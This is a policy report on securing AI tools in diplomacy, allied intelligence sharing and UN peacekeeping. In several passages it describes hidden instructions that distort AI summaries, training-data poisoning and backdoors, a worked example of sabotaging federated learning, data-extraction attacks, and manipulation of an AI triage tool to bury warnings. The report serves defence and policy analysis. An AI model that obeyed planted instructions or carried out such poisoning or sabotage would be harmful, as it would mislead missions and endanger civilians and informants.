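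That design removes the supplier's access to the ministry's questions. Leaving out the chatbot also gives an attacker less to exploit, because a translation tool does not need a searchable store of cables. Some of this protection may not last, because in 2025 the ministry planned to add automatic summaries, which a hidden instruction can distort, and later to train the system on diplomatic language, which could expose it to false documents in the ministry's archive.

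Many other states are trying to develop AI tools for their diplomatic missions, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Global Challenges*. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own assistant, which Vaswani (2026) describes as a "diplomatic second brain" based on the open-source software NanoClaw. Open-source code lets a minister's security staff inspect what the assistant does. But a homemade assistant needs the same checks as a bought one, and a minister's notes are an unusually good target.

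As part of his plan for a single State Department system, Slunkin proposes that a board drawn from several bureaus audit every major model upgrade for bias, efficiency, leaks and resistance to adversarial prompts. These audits would be useful if there were time for them, but after the sudden order to stop using Claude, auditing StateChat's new model would have meant either a delay or a period with no chatbot.

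Slunkin and Estonia's foreign intelligence service differ on the use of classified material. The service advises organisations to remove classified information from any training data, because a skilled questioner may be able to extract it. It cites Samsung employees who entered trade secrets into a chatbot in 2023. Slunkin would begin with declassified archives, but also proposes a "Conflict Watch" tool that would draw on classified reporting and data from foreign partners.

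A ministry could follow both by letting the model retrieve classified files without training on them. Software can check a user's clearance before retrieving a file, but it can't restrict access in the same way once a model has learned the file's contents. Data from partners would still need to be labelled with its origin, or the tool could treat the ministry's own claim as an ally's.

The Estonian service also recommends isolated test environments, logs of what the model writes, and training for staff to question its output. These measures cost little compared with a data centre, so ministries that can't afford their own system could adopt them first.

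Some diplomats think security already gets too much weight. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, calls security a "blanket excuse" for avoiding open-source and foreign tools that other governments use successfully. The complaint supports Kurbalija's point, because staff who wait years for an approved tool are more likely to use an unapproved one.

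### Labels and source records in shared reports

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, attaches a standard notice to products that a machine made without human involvement. As NGA director, Frank Whitworth said the agency was the first in US intelligence to do this routinely, ExecutiveGov reported. He wanted the president and military commanders to understand the notice.

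An ally can see from such a notice what it has received, but if its analyst paraphrases the product, the new report carries no notice unless the ally's own rules require one. The NGA's notice also doesn't cover an AI draft that an officer has edited, and foreign ministries are likely to produce much of their AI-assisted writing this way.

A label also can't show which sentence is wrong, and readers may not respond to it as intended. In the West Point experiment, a warning made cadets more cautious but had almost no effect on civilians.

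A fuller record would give, for each claim, the original source, the date, the AI tool that processed it and the person who checked it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend part of this for AI agents, which should show where the main points of an answer came from. But they caution that an agent with access to documents may still rely on what it learned in training, often without indicating so. An agent's list of sources may therefore leave out some of what its answer was based on, even if the sources listed are accurate.

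Intelligence services have strong reasons to withhold this information, because it can expose informants. Suppose a claim came from a deputy minister's driver on 3 March. An ally who knew this could judge the claim and recognise it if it reappeared, but anyone who broke into the ally's files could also find the driver. A ledger that nobody can edit increases the danger because the entry is permanent. The NSA and its partners accept that some old material may need deleting, though their concern is relevance rather than the safety of informants.

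Allies could share a code for each original source instead of a description. An analyst would then count two reports with the same code as one, since both rest on the same source. A trusted office would have to assign the codes at random, because an opponent could identify a source whose code was only a hash of their name. The opponent could hash the names of everyone in a ministry of 5,000 people in less than a second and look for a match.

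Random codes would also have weaknesses. Two services that unknowingly paid the same liar would give him different codes. If one code appeared only in the days after a certain committee met, an opponent could narrow down who the source was. This scheme is an illustration, and the allied guides contain nothing like it.

Open sources avoid most of the conflict, since sharing a link to a web page seldom endangers anyone. In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) argue that allies should use more open sources because they are easier to share. They also want allies to decide jointly what to collect, and the US to lift "no foreigners" restrictions on staff from the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) who work inside its intelligence agencies. These proposals predate the current wave of AI propaganda, which enters intelligence reporting mainly through open sources.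 Passing on the links would at least let an ally see when two reports rely on the same article.

### Testing together

Allies who use similar models could look for flaws together. Suppose a model gives a manipulated answer to one question in 1,000. A ministry that tries 500 questions has a

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

chance of seeing it at least once. If five ministries each try 500 different questions and share the results, the chance rises to

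1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

This safeguard helps only if everyone uses the same model, and in that case a single flaw would mislead them all. It doesn't help with a backdoor triggered by a phrase nobody would think to try.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular outside reviews and sharing threat information with trusted partners in their guidance on AI agents. Full test results are harder to share because they reveal which attacks work, both to an ally and to anyone spying on that ally.

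### Training a shared model without pooling files

Several countries may want a model that has learned from all their reporting, although none will hand over its files. The NSA and its partners list federated learning among their suggestions for such cases. It works in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends every country the same model.
2. Each country trains its copy on its own files, on its own computers.
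3. Each sends back only the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round.

The raw files stay with the country that holds them, which removes the most obvious way to steal them. The changes can still reveal something about the files, so the agencies also recommend secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, two countries agree on a secret number, say 7. One adds it to its change and the other subtracts it. The coordinator can't work out either country's change from its figure alone, but the 7s cancel out, so the total is correct.

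That secrecy makes sabotage easier. Suppose five countries contribute equally, and four honest ones each raise a certain parameter by 0.1. The fifth wants the average to come out at −1, so it sends −5.4:

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 5.4) ÷ 5 = −1

A coordinator who could see the five changes would notice the −5.4, or could use the middle value, 0.1, instead of the average. When the changes are masked, the coordinator sees only their total. Cryptographers have designed ways for a participant to prove that its change is within a limit without revealing the change, but these need more computing power.

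The finished model can leak training data too. NCSC-NZ lists attacks that reveal whether a particular document was in the training data or extract passages from it. An ally that holds the model could use them to learn what its partners had reported. Hospitals have trained medical models this way, but they have little reason to sabotage or spy on one another, as intelligence partners sometimes do. An intelligence partner may also have an intruder on its network without knowing it.

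### Binding rules, advice and evidence

None of the three allied guides creates a legal duty. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" federal bodies, defence companies and others to review the data guidance. NCSC-NZ leaves each organisation to choose its priorities. The advice becomes enforceable when a government writes it into its own rules or a contract.

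Older rules on secrecy are binding. NATO members, for instance, need the originating country's consent before they pass a classified document outside the alliance. That rule protects the source, but does not require the sender to explain where a claim came from or whether AI wrote it. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists traceability among its principles of responsible use, and each member decides how to apply it.

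In June 2026, Five Eyes intelligence officials warned in a rare joint statement that new AI models could make hacking faster and easier. The statement followed a Trump administration order that Anthropic limit access to a model, according to Democracy Now!'s *"Five Eyes" Intelligence Alliance Warns AI Models Pose Huge Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). In August, the five countries' interior and security ministers committed to working with industry on timely access to the most advanced models, and exchanged lessons from national AI exercises. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has no rule on AI-written material in shared reports. Such a rule might belong elsewhere, since these ministers mainly handle policing, borders and domestic security.

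The United States has one clearly binding measure on AI testing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Section 1534 of a defence law directs the defence secretary to set up a task force that must write common requirements for AI sandboxes, which are isolated environments for experiments and training. The duty covers the Defense Department, not the State Department.

A U.S. House of Representatives bill has sections on common policies for training AI on classified data and on an "AI security playbook". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on analytic standards and on the intelligence director's responsibility for sharing. These committee texts are not binding unless they become law.

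| Safeguard | Status | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints on datasets | Advice; six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted them | Very strong against later changes; none against false originals |
| Alarms for abrupt changes | Advice | A rule of thumb, with no test results in the guidance |
| Only low-risk tasks for agents | Advice | Tests in which hidden instructions still sometimes succeed |
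| In-house system | In use in France | The ministry's own account |
| Notice on machine-made products | NGA practice | Mixed results from a similar warning at West Point |
| Common rules for AI sandboxes | Legal duty on the US defence secretary | Too early to judge |

The guidance also offers little evidence of how often the attacks happen. In the supply chain guide, the agencies write that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The reporting they link to is the NSA's 2025 guidance, which says that malicious actors use such methods and estimates the cost, but names no victim. The supply chain guide also mentions 2025 research that found several affected organisations, but doesn't name the study. A reader who took the two guides as independent confirmation would count the same claim twice.

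## Proposed safeguards for peace operations

A foreign ministry can order its staff to follow advice on AI security, but a peace mission has much less freedom because contributing countries own much of its equipment, the host state controls the airspace and the Security Council writes the mandate. The UN has several policies relevant to AI, and experts have suggested more specific safeguards. Most of these safeguards need the consent of governments that would lose access or control.

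### Existing rules

The UN adopted its peacekeeping-intelligence policy in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The policy lets missions gather and analyse information to protect civilians and staff, but it bans clandestine methods and requires missions to stay independent of national intelligence systems. Reach-back is hard to reconcile with that independence because officials in a national capital choose what the mission sees. AI also complicates the ban on clandestine methods. A model could combine openly collected radio transcripts, patrol notes and photographs to work out where a militia commander sleeps, which a mission could otherwise learn only by spying.

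The 2021 Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping encourages missions to use technology more, partly to spot threats to civilians and peacekeepers sooner. One of its four goals is to use digital tools responsibly. The strategy is a plan, so missions do not break any rules if they fall short of its goals.

In 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI, including safety and security, data protection, human oversight and accountability. The principles apply to the UN's own bodies, so they cover radio-monitoring software that a mission runs but not an image-recognition model in a contributing country's capital. They are also general enough to leave a lot to interpretation. Two missions could both claim human oversight even if an analyst in one listened to every recording the software flagged and an officer in the other clicked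 "approve" forty times an hour.

The UN Secretariat's data protection and privacy policy dates from 2024 and builds on ten principles that UN organisations adopted in 2018. Staff need a specific purpose for collecting personal data. They should collect no more than they need, delete it when they no longer need it, and pass it on only to recipients who will protect it. The 2018 principles also serve as a benchmark for sensitive data that doesn't identify anyone by name. This matters in peacekeeping because even without names, a report from a hamlet of six families could lead an armed group to the person who made it.

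The Department of Peace Operations' December 2024 policy on information integrity asks missions to monitor, analyse and respond to false stories and hate speech. It focuses mainly on information that reaches the public around a mission, rather than on planted reports, hidden instructions and poisoned training data that reach the mission's own systems.

The peacekeeping-intelligence policy, the digital strategy and the AI principles all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They were probably written without considering an AI assistant that reads a mission's email and may follow instructions it finds there.

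### What the UN decided in 2026

The General Assembly's peacekeeping committee ended its session on 13 March with a request for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), the request covers only the safety and security of personnel, so UN staff could answer it fully without discussing mediation or warnings of attacks on civilians. The request has no deadline, but in the same paragraph the Committee asked for an update on the 2021 digital strategy before its next session, including any plans to expand Unite Aware.

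Another of the Committee's recommendations could bring AI into patrols' conversations sooner. The Committee encouraged missions to provide enough language assistants to talk to local people and, where necessary, "technical means of simultaneous translation". The recommendation doesn't mention AI or set a standard of accuracy, but translation software is the obvious way to provide this. The Committee wants translation to help with collecting information as well as delivering messages, so a mistranslated warning could end up in the incident database.

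Secretary-General António Guterres's review of peace operations began with the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. He submitted the review to the Assembly and the Security Council on 20 August 2026, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. Its recommendations do not bind governments.

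Guterres presented the review six days later. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*, he urged missions to close their "technology and capability gaps" and mentioned AI only as a feature of future weapons. He also proposed structured consultations among the Council, host states, contributing countries and the Secretariat. Those talks could be a good place to settle who may use a mission's data, though he did not suggest that.

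Members of the Security Council went a little further by setting up an informal expert group on technology. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, had recommended this in March (*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). By October, Greece and Latvia had announced the group with eight other members, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. It first met on 18 November (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

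The Council already has informal groups of this kind on women, peace and security and on climate. They need no resolution, so no permanent member can veto them, but they also can't bind anyone. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to write global AI rules, which is the General Assembly's job (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

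On 24 November the Council debated technology and conflict resolution, with Latvia's president in the chair. The debate was due to cover AI in early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Speakers came from 85 states and six organisations, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). A vice-president of Microsoft, which has an interest in how the UN buys technology, also briefed the Council.

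India came closest to addressing manipulated data when its ambassador warned, in a passage about misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, that "incomplete, inaccurate, or deliberately manipulated data through AI can undermine decision-making" (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). Guterres asked for independent oversight and common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, but a shared method would also help a mission, which could ask competing suppliers for comparable results.

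VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) summarises the opportunities and worries that speakers raised in the debate and mentions no adopted text. In 2026, UN bodies requested a report and created a discussion group, but their ideas on how missions should secure AI remained recommendations and speeches.

### What experts propose

Specialists in peace operations, Druet among them, have suggested safeguards that are more concrete than anything in the Council's debate.

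**Joint cyber threat assessments.** The UN, its missions and the contributing countries would jointly assess who might attack a mission's systems, how, and which systems to protect first. Each contingent that runs its own network now sees only the attacks on that network. If three contingents each dismissed the same failed sign-ins as a nuisance in one week, a shared assessment could reveal that they were part of one campaign.

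An honest assessment could be difficult to agree on because it might name the host state, a contributing country or a permanent member of the Council. It is also rarely certain who is responsible for an attack. Security Council Report explains that attackers can hide behind proxy servers or imitate another group, and that tracing an attack to a device may not reveal who ordered it. The countries with the best evidence may not want to show how they got it. An assessment that described methods and weak points without naming culprits would be easier to agree on. A mission could still use it to decide which passwords to change, but it would be less helpful in deciding which officers should see a patrol plan.

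If the UN owned the sensors, it would keep the recordings, as Druet recommends, but it would have to pay for the equipment and either find trained crews among its members or hire them from companies. It could start with equipment that needs little specialist skill, such as fixed cameras like those along the buffer zone in Cyprus. Contingents could still film with their own cameras.

**Data clauses with contributing countries.** The UN signs a memorandum of understanding with each country that sends a unit, covering matters such as equipment and payment. The peacekeeping committee already wants these agreements to include minimum medical standards, so they could also set minimum standards for data. A clause might require a contingent to

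- tell the mission when it sends recordings home, and which AI tools will process them
- hand over a full recording on request
- delete the copies in its capital by an agreed date
- report any breach of the servers that hold them

National secrecy laws may forbid some of this, and the UN can't inspect a defence ministry's servers to check whether anyone deleted a file. It could, however, withhold money. The Committee already supports suspending payments for individual members of a unit after a substantiated case of sexual exploitation or abuse. But it is much harder to substantiate that a government kept a copy of a video, and the UN may not want a dispute with a country whose soldiers it can't replace.

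A **custody record** documents an item's provenance by logging who collected it, who has held it and what they did to it. For example, when a contingent's drone lands after filming a road for six hours, a mission officer takes a digital fingerprint of the file and notes its length before the contingent sends it to its capital. If the capital later returns an edited version of the whole film, the fingerprints won't match.

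If the capital returns only two photographs and a paragraph, the analyst can't tell from the film's fingerprint what the officials left out. The note of the film's length is more useful, because it lets the analyst work out that nearly six hours remain unseen. The mission can then ask for the rest, or at least avoid recording the road as empty.

These records need an officer who is present when the drone lands and a fingerprinting device that the contingent doesn't control. For witness statements, the log would also need codes instead of names, because it could expose a source, like a detailed record in a shared intelligence report.

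**Secure supply chains.** Missions would check who makes the hardware, software and models they use, who can update them and who could switch them off. The allied cyber agencies' guides describe how a government can do this. The UN has a harder task because its purchases are subject to four principles, which the Committee wants it to follow strictly: best value for money, fairness and transparency, effective international competition, and the interest of the UN.

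A government can exclude a supplier because it distrusts the supplier's home country. If the UN did the same, it would offend one of its own members and might break the rule on competition. Technical requirements that apply to every bidder would be easier to defend, such as updates that the UN can test before installing them, or a model that runs without a connection to its maker. These requirements would not cover the equipment that contingents bring, because their own governments buy it.

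Missions could store less data, because deleted records cannot be stolen. This would cost little, and the UN could largely do it without outside approval. The main drawback is weaker early warning, because forecasts rely on past data.

Suppose a mission files 100 witness reports a month, and a district suffers one attack a month on average. If attacks happen independently, the typical error in an attack rate estimated from *n* past attacks is about

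1 ÷ √*n*

as a share of the rate itself.

| Records kept for | Witness reports a thief could take | Attacks in the record | Typical error in the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,200 | 12 | 29% |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 24 | 20% |
| 5 years | 6,000 | 60 | 13% |

Five years of records give an estimate more than twice as precise as one year's, but expose five times as many witnesses. The mission could avoid most of this trade-off by deleting the interviews and keeping the date, place and type of each attack, which would leave the estimate just as precise. However, it could then no longer use the interviews to check whether someone had planted an entry, and prosecutors might need them. The Committee is pressing for more investigations of attacks on peacekeepers, and these depend on the same kind of evidence.

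A closing mission has to decide all at once which data to keep. The mandate of the mission in Lebanon expires at the end of 2026, and its radar records, patrol logs and contact lists will need an owner or a deletion date. In its latest report, the Committee asks every mission for a withdrawal plan with regular drills and a clear chain of command, but that paragraph concerns personnel safety and doesn't mention data.

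Druet suggests that missions share information openly with all parties when a host state can read their files but an armed group can't. This works well for facts about a ceasefire. The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine published regular reports of what they saw, so neither side could gain much by stealing them early.

Openness works badly for information given in confidence. A government might secretly be willing to pull its troops back by up to 30 kilometres, while an armed group would accept 10. If both know that the mediator will share everything, the government may offer only 15 and the group may insist on 25. The mediator would see no possible deal, although one exists. Witness statements and patrol routes are also too dangerous to publish. A mission would therefore have to separate the facts it can share with everyone from the secrets it should write down as little as possible. It could safely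 give the shareable facts to an AI assistant.

### Why adoption is slow

Security measures are easy to cut when governments reduce missions' budgets, as they recently have, because a successful measure produces no visible result. If a tool replaces two analysts, testing it reduces that year's savings and may prevent a loss that nobody would have traced to the tool. The Committee wants the UN to expand Unite Aware "within existing frameworks and resources", and the same limit would presumably apply to protecting it.

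The cheapest proposals tend to meet the most political resistance. A data clause costs little beyond lawyers' time, but a contributing country has to accept it. UN-owned drones would require less from contributing countries but cost much more.

**Host-state sovereignty.** The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supply the vast majority of UN peacekeepers, responded to Guterres's August speech on the review by reaffirming that peacekeeping rests on the consent of the parties. In November, India similarly asked that new technology in conflicts respect sovereignty. Many governments therefore see strict limits on a mission's sensors as a safeguard in themselves. Some have hosted missions or may do so in the future, and few would want foreign drones and phone interceptors operating in their country without permission.

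The Secretary-General's review also favours stronger partnerships with host states, which usually means sharing more information with them. That is sensible where the government is protecting its people, but where its soldiers are among those attacking civilians, the mission needs to withhold some of its data from the government. No general rule can determine in advance which kind of government a mission will face.

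Security Council Report found that disagreements, particularly among the five permanent members, have made it harder for the Council to agree on formal texts about technology. Russia has reservations about a broad role for the Council on AI, according to Sada Elbalad. Klare (2026) reported that the United States stayed away from the first UN-sponsored talks on military AI, held in Geneva in June. Wide support doesn't always overcome such resistance. A week before the Council's debate, around 100 countries had failed to secure negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty.

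Governments also disagree about what security means here. Some want only to protect computers and networks from attack. Others speak of "information security", which, Security Council Report explains, also covers harmful content and the state's role in regulating it. Under this broader definition, a government could object to a mission's radio station, or to software that collects its citizens' posts, as a threat to its security.

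Progress through the expert group therefore depends on members who already agree. They could share lessons and suggest wording for the next mission's mandate. A mandate would still need a resolution, which any permanent member could block. Security Council Report also suggests a less ambitious step, in which the Secretariat would compile the wording on technology that the Council has already accepted so that members don't have to renegotiate it each time.

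### Using AI despite the risks, or holding back

Supporters of AI in peacekeeping argue that missions need it. Yeni Şafak reported that Guterres told the Council AI could improve logistics, maintenance, planning and awareness of what is happening around a mission, and that faster analysis could provide evidence for mediation and for protecting civilians. Vietnam asked the UN to use more technology in early warning. The Council called technology a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping in 2021. With fewer soldiers, a mission depends more on sending each patrol to the right place. Avoiding AI also leaves older risks in place, since hackers broke into UN systems in 2019 and 2021, before missions had chatbots.

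Part of the argument for restraint is that peacekeeping depends on human contact. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that no AI, however sophisticated, could "replace people in building bridges" and dealing directly with the parties (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Russia has an interest in what missions can see, and researchers have traced disinformation against some of them to outlets with Russian financial ties. But its interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Vietnam also told the Council that technology can't substitute for political dialogue, even while asking for more technology.

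Security is also a reason for restraint. Security Council Report warns that the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. A mission that has cut its analysts' posts and moved its records into a new system can't easily return to its old methods.

Much depends on how often someone manipulates the tool, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a mission receives 400 reports a day, one of which warns of an attack, and its analysts have time for 100. An AI tool ranks the reports by urgency, placing a genuine warning in its top 100 in 80 percent of cases and in its top 80 in 75 percent. Now suppose an armed group has learned to keep a particular warning far down the list, perhaps by flooding the mission with more alarming rumours.

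| What the analysts read | Chance of reading an ordinary warning | Chance of reading a warning that the group has buried |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reports at random | 25% | 25% |
| The tool's top 100 | 80% | 0% |
| The tool's top 80, and 20 at random from the rest | 77% | 6% |

If an armed group could bury warnings of fewer than about 69 percent of its attacks, the mission would still read warnings of more attacks in the tool's top 100 than by reading at random. But the group would bury the warnings that mattered most to it, so an average over all attacks understates the harm. The comparison is also too favourable to the tool because real analysts don't read at random.

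Reserving part of the analysts' reading for 20 randomly chosen reports lowers performance on ordinary warnings by only three points, but it protects poorly against manipulation. It works better when more reports mention the attack. If ten separate reports mentioned it and the group had buried them all, analysts would find at least one 48 percent of the time by reading 20 reports at random, and about 95 percent of the time by reading 100.

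A mission can decide task by task whether to use AI. Guterres's list includes maintenance, where a manipulated forecast might leave a truck waiting for a part. Logistics is riskier than it sounds, because supply schedules show where convoys will be. Summaries of witness interviews are the hardest to justify, because a leak could get someone killed and an omission would be hard to notice. A mission that followed the allied cyber agencies' advice on low-risk tasks would start with spare-parts forecasts and wait to summarize interviews until custody records and data clauses are in place.
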